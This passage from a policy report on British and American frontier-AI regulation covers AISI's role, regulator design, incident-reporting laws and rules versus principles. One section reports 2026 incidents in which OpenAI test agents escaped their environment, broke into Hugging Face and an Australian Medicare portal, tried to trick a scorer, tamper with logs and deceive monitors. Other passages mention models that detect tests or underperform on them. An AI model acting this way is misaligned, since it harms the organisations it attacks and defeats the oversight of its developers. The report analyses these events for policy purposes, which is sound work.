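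However, trust has not given AISI reliable access to models. In 2024 the House of Commons science committee reported that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the previous year's AI summit. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee asked the next government to identify any companies that had refused. Two years later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test. A law would give AISI a basis for insisting on access when a company refused, even if some of the friendlier conversations stopped.

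The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposes a middle course. Developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to AISI, while the separate oversight body would have the power to ban and punish. This would fix the access problem without making AISI an enforcer. But the committee also wants the oversight body to test AI systems, so Parliament would have to divide the testing clearly between the two bodies, or a developer might have to put the same model through two sets of tests.

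Britain already uses both arrangements in other fields. In aviation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch can examine wreckage and question witnesses to prevent future accidents, but it does not assign blame. A separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, makes and enforces safety rules. For vaccines, the laboratory that independently tests batches belongs to the MHRA, the same agency that decides whether a company may sell them. Vaccine makers cooperate because they cannot sell a batch that has not passed.

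For now, AISI's work looks more like accident investigation than vaccine testing. Scientists know what a good batch of vaccine should contain, but AISI is still inventing many of its tests and needs the developers' help to do so. That favours keeping the regulator separate from AISI and giving AISI a legal right to see models. The law could also stop the regulator from using what engineers tell AISI to fine their employer, except where AISI finds a serious danger. The exception would make engineers somewhat less candid, but without it AISI might know that a model was dangerous and be unable to tell the only body that could stop it.

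Keeping the regulator separate from AISI also has a drawback, because the two would compete to hire the few people who can judge whether a frontier model is safe. If AISI hired nearly all of them, the regulator could do little except accept its advice.

Ministers have kept AISI advisory so far. When asked in April 2026 about compulsory safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan replied that AISI's role was to build evidence and inform government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament. But AISI's influence is growing. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Burnham announced in November that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and that AISI was expected to propose international technical standards before the next G20 meeting. If other countries adopted those standards,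 AISI would be writing rules that no British body could enforce.

### What sector regulators want, and the comparison with medicines

The existing regulators are wary of a powerful new AI body. Ofcom's Andrew Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that, if Parliament created a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. He accepted that some products would need discussion, such as a chatbot that acts as both companion and therapist. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC stressed that AI "is not one thing", since it includes both facial recognition tools and general-purpose models. According to Mondaq, the ICO told the inquiry that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

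Regulators have an interest in keeping their responsibilities, but they also have good practical reasons to prefer coordination. Creating a new regulator could take years, and experienced staff might leave existing regulators to join it. Companies would spend some of that time arguing about which body was in charge. Extra money for the EHRC could pay for more investigations within months.

Breeze and Stephenson were replying to Baroness Chakrabarti, who had compared AI with medicines. She said medicines are big business and do enormous good but can also do a lot of damage, and that no developed country would consider going without a medicines regulator. Medicines also raise questions of privacy and human rights, but that does not make a specialist regulator unnecessary.

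The way Britain divides responsibility for medicines strengthens her point. The MHRA works alongside separate bodies that regulate doctors and inspect hospitals, without making them redundant. If a drug is contaminated, the MHRA can recall the batch everywhere instead of waiting for each hospital to notice that its patients are ill.

In the bank and hospital example, the developer's faulty update is like the contaminated batch. A central body could deal with the update at the source while the FCA and the health regulators dealt with what the bank and the hospital had done. This is a strong argument for giving somebody authority over the model, and it fits a frontier-only regulator best. It is a weaker argument for a single regulator of everything that uses AI, because the MHRA does not regulate every product that contains a chemical.

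### Staff, money and information

Any of these bodies would have to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. In 2025 AISI advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, a high salary for the British civil service but far less than a leading developer may pay for the same skills. AISI can also offer interesting work and early access to models, but a regulator whose staff mostly checked documents would have more trouble attracting people who could work at Anthropic.

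AISI is already large for such an institute, with more than 100 technical specialists. Its American counterpart, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. The report puts that at around an eighth of AISI's budget, which implies that AISI gets roughly $80 million. If one specialist cost $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computing. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, therefore spends much less on its testing institute than Britain does, although American intelligence agencies and national laboratories also have relevant experts.

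Even AISI's budget would not cover approving thousands of products. A coordinating body could manage with a few dozen people, since it would rely on other regulators for most investigations. A frontier-only regulator would need enough experts to question perhaps ten companies closely. The Joint Committee's single regulator would need those experts as well as investigators, complaints staff and people who understood each sector.

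AI companies could help fund a central body. In 2024 the Commons science committee called the government's £10 million for regulators "clearly insufficient" and suggested considering a levy on industry, according to Wiggin. The FCA already raises its budget from the firms it regulates. A compulsory levy would be safer than the voluntary contributions that might fund Hassabis's standards body, because a developer could not threaten to stop paying after an unfavourable decision. The levy would have to rise with company size, or a start-up with one model might pay as much as Google.

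The body would also need legal powers to obtain and share information. British financial law makes it a crime for FCA staff to pass on confidential information about a firm unless an exception applies. In the example, the FCA might know that 40 customers of a bank had received wrong figures but be unable to send the bank's files to a new AI Authority. Parliament would have to write an exception for the Authority and do the same for health regulators, or the Authority could miss most of the patterns it was set up to spot.

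Sharing also creates a security problem, because a central file of reported weaknesses in frontier models would be useful to anyone who wants to exploit them. The public incident record that the Joint Committee proposes could help researchers and journalists, but it would have to leave out details that show how to repeat an attack.

### Independence from ministers and companies

Independence matters because ministers want AI investment, and a safety decision could drive some of it away. DSIT, which runs AISI, is also responsible for helping the AI industry grow. ControlAI calls its proposed regulator independent but would leave it under DSIT. Holmes's bill would let the Secretary of State change the AI Authority's functions or, after consultation, dissolve it. These powers could discourage the authority from criticising the government's AI policy.

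Ministers have changed AISI's direction without legislation. They founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Joint Committee noted a related shift in government policy from broad safety concerns to narrower security concerns. A statute could set AISI's purposes, so that a minister who wanted to drop work on discrimination, for example, would have to persuade Parliament.

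A statute does not guarantee independence, though. In January 2025 the British government replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, a statutory body, because it wanted more emphasis on growth. The interim chair had run Amazon's British business. A stronger law could give the head of an AI regulator a fixed term, allow dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity, and require ministers to publish any instructions they gave. William Malcolm of the ICO told the Joint Committee that he would like any oversight body under the Council of Europe's AI treaty to keep its independence.

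Companies can influence a regulator without breaking any rules. They have most of the technical knowledge, they employ the people the regulator wants to hire, and they can offer its staff better-paid jobs when they leave. Regulators may gradually adopt the industry's view of what is reasonable, a problem that economists call regulatory capture. The risk is probably greater for a frontier-only regulator, which would deal with the same few companies every week, than for a single regulator that also heard from patients, tenants and job applicants.

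A ban on joining a developer for two years after leaving the regulator would reduce one temptation, but it would also discourage researchers who plan to spend only a few years in government, and AISI depends heavily on them. A ban on owning shares in AI companies would deter fewer recruits. Publishing the reasons for decisions, with dangerous details removed, would let outside experts see whether the regulator kept accepting weak evidence from the same company.

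Strict rules can favour the largest companies. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that OpenAI, which supports mandatory safety requirements, could afford expensive independent testing much more easily than a small rival. Focusing the rules on the biggest developers, as OpenAI wants, would avoid most of this harm today, but a regulator would still need to watch for requirements that protect those developers from companies that are catching up.

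### American proposals for an expert agency

Americans have debated similar ideas since at least May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured creating an agency to license the most capable AI systems. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent oversight body that would register developers of advanced models and audit those seeking licences. Their outline included strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, which suggests they took the risk of regulatory capture seriously. Senator Michael Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 would have created a five-member expert commission to regulate digital platforms, including some that rely on AI.

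None of these proposals became law, but they offer two models Congress could still use. A licensing body for advanced AI resembles the British frontier-only regulator. A commission for digital platforms would see more of how companies use AI, but would have to split its attention between frontier models and matters such as competition between social networks. The Sanders-Casar bill would instead give the work to a Department of Artificial Intelligence under a cabinet secretary, which would make the President clearly responsible but give up most of the regulator's independence.

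Even a commission might have little protection from the White House. Congress has traditionally tried to protect such bodies by limiting the President's power to dismiss their members. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep two board members out of office while they challenged their dismissals, although the law allowed him to dismiss them only for specific reasons. A fixed term might therefore not protect the members of a new AI commission.

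Trump has instead chosen a body inside his own administration. On 4 October 2026 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. A president cannot give the force power to license or fine developers unless Congress has already granted that power to the executive branch. The force could still coordinate departments that have their own powers, such as Commerce with its export controls. Clayton's intelligence role could also help the force warn developers about foreign attempts to steal their models, since intelligence agencies may learn of an attempt before the developer does.

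## Whether legal duties change what developers do

A regulator can use its powers only if it learns about a problem in time. Two incidents in 2026 can be used to check whether reporting laws would have helped. In both, OpenAI's agents got into another organisation's computers during testing. OpenAI disclosed one incident to the victim within about a day of discovering it and the other after at least four weeks.

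### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 8 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised part of Hugging Face's systems while looking for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype that did most of the damage. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

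Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The next day OpenAI linked the attack to its agents and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

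OpenAI responded quickly once it understood what had happened, but it had missed earlier chances to find out. An alert on 27 June led its staff to unusual activity by agents inside its research network, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. They blocked the routes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

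### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and read non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and test runs. It did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it the next day. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

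Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### What each law would have required

The table shows how the reporting duties of six jurisdictions apply to both incidents. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, so their rows show what those laws would have required.

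| Law | Covers internal testing? | Hugging Face reportable? | Medicare reportable? | Whom to tell, and when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Yes | No, according to a state official; arguable | Almost certainly not | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Same definition as California | Almost certainly not | Office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
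| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Yes | Same definition as California | Almost certainly not | Emergency management agency and Attorney General, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act (in force, but no fines before 2 August 2026) | Disputed if the model is not on the market | Probably, for a company that signed the Code of Practice | Doubtful | AI Office, within five days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
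| UK (no frontier law) | No | No | No | Nobody | None |
| Australia (no AI reporting law) | No | No | No | Nobody | None |

California's law does not exclude internal testing. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, it requires incident reports to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

The obstacle is the definition of a "critical safety incident" that New York and Illinois share. The Institute for Law & AI points out that three of its four categories require actual harm, and nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

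The break-in comes fairly close to this. Greenblatt (2026), who helped review the incident for METR, reported that agents had spent days trying to trick the test's scorer and had tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI could answer that cheating an automated scorer is different from deceiving the company. It could also say that it had designed the test to provoke bad behaviour, but that answer is weaker because the test was meant to measure hacking. As KQED put it, the company had told the models to hack but had not told them to break into another company's servers.

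The hardest question is whether the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Hundreds of agents cooperating to attack a company plausibly did so, but no court has interpreted the phrase. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

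The Medicare incident is easier to classify. California would not have required a report, because the agent caused no known injury and there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. The Hugging Face break-in probably meets that description, but the prototype was never intended for release, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not apply to it. The Commission would have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol if European customers could already use it, and a weaker one over the Medicare portal, where the damage was small and happened in Australia.

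Neither Britain nor Australia requires a developer to report when its model attacks someone. Their breach-notification laws mostly require the organisation that holds the data to report, and often apply only to personal data. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, also focuses on organisations that might be attacked. A briefing for the Australian minister responsible for Medicare said the breach had no regulatory implications. The Australian government is still considering whether OpenAI broke any existing law. Hacking offences are hard to apply because they usually require a person who meant to gain unauthorised access.

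### Would the deadlines have made a difference?

If the American definition had covered both incidents, the deadlines for the Hugging Face incident would have been 4 August in California and 23 July in New York, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly before either date. For the Medicare incident, counting from 12 August, the deadlines would have been 27 August in California and 15 August in New York, and OpenAI would have missed both by at least two weeks.

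However, a report would have gone to officials in California or New York. None of the three state laws requires a developer to notify the organisation its model attacked. California officials might have alerted the Australian government, but the law would not have required them to pass the report on. Australians could not have requested a copy, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state would share the reports with the legislature and the governor, possibly after companies had removed trade secrets.

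The most useful report about the Hugging Face breach would have covered the events of 5 July. A 72-hour deadline from that day would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp at the time the significance of the agents' communication with one another. Filing a report to the state would not by itself have stopped the agents, but having to sign one would have given a leader a reason to ask what they were doing before testing resumed.

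None of these laws clearly required such a report, since at that point the agents had hurt nobody and had mainly damaged OpenAI's own systems. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because the same fault may cause a crash next time. A similar rule for AI would need limits, or companies would report every test on which a model cheated. It could start with cases where a model gains administrator control of a system or gets past a barrier between it and the internet.

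OpenAI has since asked California to change SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in but might not cover the Medicare incident, because a court could doubt that unpublished statistics and program settings were confidential. A duty to monitor also does not oblige anyone to tell the victim, so California would need to add that requirement separately.

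### California's lawsuit

California had options besides SB 53. On 16 November its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Press accounts describe claims under older public nuisance and unfair competition laws, and do not mention SB 53.

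According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and any profits OpenAI made from the practices he is challenging. The suit would also force OpenAI to introduce monitoring and secure test environments. The penalty per violation is far smaller than SB 53's, but a court order could control how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53 leaves to the company.

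The two sides disagree about OpenAI's openness as well as its safety. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta served a subpoena in September and that his office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about its incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab had identified. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's claim that OpenAI's models "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If he can prove that, it will be harder to argue that SB 53's deception category had nothing to do with the case.

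If the suit succeeds, developers will learn that general law can punish careless testing even when no AI statute applies, but they will learn it only after the damage. In June, a company that wanted to obey the law would have found no instructions in it on how to isolate a test or whom to call when an agent escaped.

### Voluntary disclosure, on OpenAI's terms

These incidents offer considerable support for letting developers regulate themselves. OpenAI published a long account of its own failures and paused some training, although no AI law clearly required it to. It has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and said it was spending over $500,000 a day to search old records for more. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once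 fought*. OpenAI's behaviour also improved. When another agent got into a New South Wales government system around the end of September, OpenAI notified the state within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

OpenAI found the Medicare incident because it chose to search its old runs. A badly designed law might have discouraged that search. If OpenAI could have been fined for every incident it found, its lawyers might have advised against looking. Legislators could reduce this risk by punishing late reports but not prompt ones, or by requiring developers to search.

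Critics can answer that OpenAI chose when to disclose and what outsiders could examine. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a review based on six days at OpenAI's offices. They say that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those they note. But OpenAI set the review period as 7 to 13 July, which left out the alert of 27 June and the discoveries of 5 July. OpenAI disclosed those events in its own report, but the independent review did not cover how the company had handled them.

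Kwon told the hearing in Sydney that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its "voluntary actions" and should have consulted more people. He said it was better to inform those affected even with partial information, and that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting in Australia and elsewhere (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). A law could also have named an official to receive the warning, which instead sat in a public inbox for a day and a half after OpenAI emailed it.

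OpenAI acted within a day when the victim had already announced an attack and gone to the police, but took at least four weeks when the victim knew nothing. This difference is what one would expect if fear of exposure drives disclosure. But OpenAI may simply have thought the Medicare incident less urgent, since the agent had taken little and no longer had access. Government agencies can also prefer to control the news. The Australian agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

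### Separating the law from other pressures

Researchers could measure how long developers take to report incidents before and after New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027. Faster reporting on its own would be weak evidence that the laws caused it, because the scandals of 2026 gave every developer a reason to report faster in 2027 even without the laws.

A more informative test would compare incidents just inside the legal definition with similar ones just outside it, at the same companies and in the same months. Both kinds of incident risk bad publicity, but the legal duty covers only the first. If developers reported the covered incidents in three days and took a month to report the others, the law would be the most likely explanation. The result would still be rough, because there are perhaps ten companies with a few incidents each.

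Researchers also need to know about incidents that developers never reported. They could track the share of incidents first revealed by a victim or a whistleblower, which should fall if reporting laws work. Internal records might also show whether a manager told the victim because a lawyer mentioned a deadline or because a journalist had called. Bonta's lawsuit may bring some of these records into court.

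California's secrecy rules prevent outsiders from doing most of this work. The state's anonymised summaries could at least include how many days passed between the discovery and reporting of each incident, without revealing the company or how the attack worked.

### Data breaches and carbon emissions

California has tried mandatory reporting before. In 2003 it became the first American state to require companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. In other states, companies could still mostly decide for themselves. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint revealed that it had sold personal records to identity thieves. It first notified about 35,000 Californians, as the law required. It told more than 100,000 people elsewhere only after a public outcry put its reputation at risk.

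Most other states soon passed similar laws, but at different times, so researchers could compare states that had one with states that did not yet. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) makes this comparison using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and estimates that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average. The effect is modest, and the complaints cannot show how much of it came from companies improving their security and how much from victims protecting their accounts.

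A British rule gives more direct evidence about companies' conduct. Since 2013, listed companies have had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, which some had previously done voluntarily. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar et al., 2021) compared these companies with similar ones in other European countries and found that the British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. The EU's carbon market already measured emissions at the companies' plants, so the researchers could tell that the companies had polluted less and not just changed their reporting.

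Nobody has an equivalent measure of how often AI agents escape, but the data breach laws have two features that SB 53 lacks. The duty begins when someone takes the data, whether or not anyone is hurt, and the company must tell the people affected. But California's breach law now allows companies 30 days to give notice. If OpenAI learned about the Medicare incident on 12 August, a rule with the same deadline would have given it until 11 September, a day longer than it took.

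## How specific the obligations should be

A specific duty, such as a 30-day deadline for giving notice, is easy to check, but a company can wait until the thirtieth day without breaking the law. A legislature could instead require notice "without undue delay". That wording would give a slow company less of an excuse, but nobody would know for certain what it required until courts had decided a few cases.

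Legal scholars call a precise duty a rule and a general one a principle. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with driving. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. The limit is too high in fog and perhaps needlessly low on an empty motorway. The principle suits both conditions, but it depends on the driver's judgement, and the police would have to argue each case instead of reading a speed camera.

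A government can decide separately how specific each duty in a law should be. Schuett and colleagues place each duty on a scale from general to specific. California's SB 53, for example, combines exact reporting deadlines with open-ended safety frameworks.

### What financial regulators learned

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which the FCA and another regulator replaced in 2013, was a well-known advocate of regulating by principles. Julia Black's *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008) studies its approach. The FSA's eleven general principles covered matters such as integrity, skill and the fair treatment of customers. It argued that detailed rules had failed to stop firms misselling financial products, and that principles would survive changes in the market and be easier for senior managers to understand. It also thought that a mass of detail encouraged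 firms to obey the letter of the rules and ignore their purpose. People who want principles for frontier AI make similar arguments.

The FSA's handbook still ran to several thousand pages. Black thinks regulators need both principles and detailed rules, because some areas require detail and regulators can use principles to catch firms that exploit gaps in the rules. She also describes problems that better drafting would not solve. A firm that does not know what the regulator will accept may become very cautious, so a flexible principle can produce rigid behaviour. Principles can also build trust between a regulator and the firms it supervises, but they work only if some trust already exists.

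After the 2007 run on Northern Rock, a bank the FSA supervised, a committee of MPs found a "substantial failure of regulation". Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, wrote that the financial crisis had badly damaged the reputation of principles, but that detailed rules had not done much better. The crisis is therefore weak evidence for rules. The MPs criticised how the FSA had supervised the bank, and more rules might not have helped a regulator that was monitoring the wrong things.

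Enforcing a principle is awkward because a company may honestly disagree with the regulator about what the principle requires. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, suggests handling this with a pyramid of enforcement. The regulator begins with persuasion and, if the company does not cooperate, moves up to warnings, fines and finally the loss of its licence. Most cases should end near the bottom because companies know the regulator can impose harsher penalties. The European Commission has several such steps under the AI Act. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can do little except sue for a fine, which is a clumsy way to settle what an "adequate" test is.

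Ayres and Braithwaite also discuss an arrangement in which each company writes its own rules and a regulator approves them or sends them back. Breaking the approved rules is an offence. SB 53 is similar but does not require approval, so a developer can comply with the law even if its framework is weak.

### One duty written three ways

Several of the 2026 incidents happened before a model's release, so suppose Parliament wanted developers to assess each new frontier model before using it internally. Written as a principle, the duty might be: "Before using a model internally, a developer must take adequate steps to find out whether that use could cause serious harm."

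A standard with stated factors would keep this general duty and list what the regulator must consider in judging whether the steps were adequate. The list might include how much more capable the model seems than the last one, which computers and data it will have access to, how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities, and whether anyone outside the development team checked the results.

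A rule would specify a test and a score. If there were an official hacking test, for example, the rule might require the developer to run it with the model's safeguards switched off and allow the model ten attempts at each task. If the model completed at least 20% of the tasks, the developer could not give it internet access.

| | Principle | Standard with stated factors | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
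| How a company complies | Chooses its own tests and records why they were adequate | Does the same and deals with every factor | Runs the official test and cuts off internet access if the score is 20% or more |
| How it could evade the duty | Runs easy tests and calls them adequate | Decides to go ahead, then writes a paragraph on each factor | Trains the model to do badly on the official tasks |
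| How a regulator proves a breach | Expert evidence that the steps fell well short of what the risk required | Expert evidence on particular factors, such as records showing that testers had only two days | Test logs, or a repeat of the test with a higher score |
| What happens when the test becomes obsolete | The company must find a better one, with no change in the law | The same, although the list may eventually omit something important | The company need only run the old test until someone amends the rule |

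The three versions would have different effects if a model scored 14% on the official test but completed 45% of the tasks after an engineer gave it better software tools. If the official method did not include those tools, the company would have obeyed the rule and could connect the model to the internet. It would probably have broken the principle by ignoring evidence of danger, but the regulator would have to learn what the engineer found before it could act. The standard explicitly lists the testers' effort as a factor, so the regulator would know to ask about it and the company would expect the question.

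Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full abilities. Schuett and colleagues point out that the best method can differ between models, and that a developer's own staff usually know it best. A rule that required every developer to use the same method would therefore suit some models badly from the day it took effect.

When a rule names a specific test, companies can also find ways to cheat on it. Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test was running. Schuett and colleagues cite the scandal as a warning about firms that game rules. An AI model could similarly detect that it was being tested and behave differently, even if no engineer had designed it to.

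Tests can also become obsolete because the danger changes. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. An official test designed for one agent working alone could have missed that danger, and the rule would not have required anything more. Under the principle, a company that noticed its agents communicating in unexpected ways would have to consider whether its tests were still adequate.

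### The argument for rules

One argument for rules is that companies are more likely to obey a law if they know what it requires, which is plausible for companies that want to obey. Another is that officials can easily check whether a company has followed a rule. The example supports this, since reading test logs takes much less expertise than arguing about adequacy.

The argument also assumes that complying with the rule reduces the danger, which is its weakest premise. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues described evaluating frontier models as "more art than science". AISI's letter to the Prime Minister in November 2026 suggests that the science of safety is far from settled. If legislators choose the wrong test, certainty makes things worse, because every company will confidently run the same useless test.

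Legal certainty also matters less to frontier AI developers than to most companies. A corner shop needs to know exactly what the law requires because it cannot afford a mistake, but Schuett and colleagues argue that the few companies building frontier models are rich enough to cope with uncertain duties. A law that also covered much smaller developers would need more precise rules, or at least clear guidance.

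### The argument for principles

Schuett and colleagues argue that governments should set goals and let developers choose how to meet them, because the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to invent better ones. But developers' commercial interests differ from the public's, so officials and independent evaluators must supervise them closely. The chapter suggests that some regulators could work permanently in developers' offices.

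A developer might have to submit a safety case before it releases a model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The regulator does not tell the developer which tests to run, but can reject a safety case that leaves out an obvious danger.

This approach depends heavily on the premise that officials can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can design them. That is true in many fields, but a developer's staff may know best how to bring out their model's abilities, in which case an official who sees a low score cannot easily tell whether the model is weak or was poorly tested. The official could ask for the logs, compare several companies' methods and bring in independent evaluators. The premise therefore probably holds for a regulator with good access and enough experts, but not for one that only reads what companies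 send it.

Schuett and colleagues admit that developers' incentives are not a clear argument for either principles or rules. A company that wanted to save money on safety could interpret a principle loosely or look for loopholes in a rule.

Another objection is that principles may let developers excuse poor practice. If every developer runs the same weak test, each can point to the others as proof that its own test was adequate. An American appeals court rejected this reasoning in a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, after two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Most tugs did not carry reliable radios, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A frontier AI law could similarly provide that following common practice does not by itself prove that a developer's test was adequate. This would matter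 a good deal, because Stelling and colleagues gave most developers' safety frameworks low scores.

Ritchie and colleagues apply the argument for principles to Britain. They propose that developers must not impose intolerable risks on society, must take measures to prevent theft of their models, and must give relevant information to regulators, users and companies that build on the models. An expert regulator could adapt its requirements as the technology changed. The proposal is attractively simple, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is how large a chance of catastrophe is intolerable. A company that stands to profit from a release should not make the final decision on that.

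The agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because Markus Anderljung co-wrote both and Ritchie and colleagues cite the earlier paper to support using principles.

### Codes, standards and safe harbours

A law can combine a general duty with detailed guidance on how to meet it. British workplace safety law has done this since 1974. Employers must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the safety regulator approves codes of practice for particular dangers. An employer does not commit an offence merely by not following a code, but if it is prosecuted, it must show that it met its duty in some other way. The EU's Code of Practice for AI models has a similar role.

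In the internal-use example, a code could recommend the official hacking test. A developer could use a better test if it was prepared to defend the choice, but would find it hard to justify using a worse one. The regulator could replace the recommended test without a new Act of Parliament.

Technical standards offer similar detail, but a standards body writes them. These bodies are often slow because many organisations have to agree. Companies may also dominate them and choose standards that are cheap to meet. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a regulator can keep some control by deciding for itself whether following a standard counts as obeying the law. They also warn against writing too much detail into voluntary standards at this stage, because standards bodies know less than developers about the newest models.

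A safe harbour gives companies more certainty because those that take the steps set out in the law will not face a penalty under the general duty. Ohio adopted a version of this for cybersecurity in 2018. A company sued over a data breach can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably followed a recognised framework. This rewards companies for good security without requiring them all to use the same kind.

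A safe harbour for frontier AI could become dangerous when its test goes out of date. The developer whose model scored 14% and then 45% would have passed the official test, so a badly written safe harbour would protect it even though it knew about the danger. The protection should therefore end on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it, and should never cover a company that had good reason to think the test was misleading. Bommasani and colleagues instead use "safe harbor" to mean legal protection for outside researchers who test models, which carries much less risk of excusing a careless developer.

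### Letting ministers or regulators fill in the detail

Parliament could also put the general duty in an Act and let ministers or a regulator add the details through secondary legislation. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommends this for most technical matters, including thresholds, evaluation methods, access to models and the format of reports. Anderljung contributed to that paper too, as did staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, although contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it.

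The institute opposes copying companies' voluntary commitments into an Act, partly because some would work badly as law. Schuett and colleagues think legislation could be at least as specific as the commitments companies made in Seoul. Their view seems stronger on this point, because an Act that required less than companies had already accepted would let them abandon public promises. Parliament could still leave the tests and scores to regulations.

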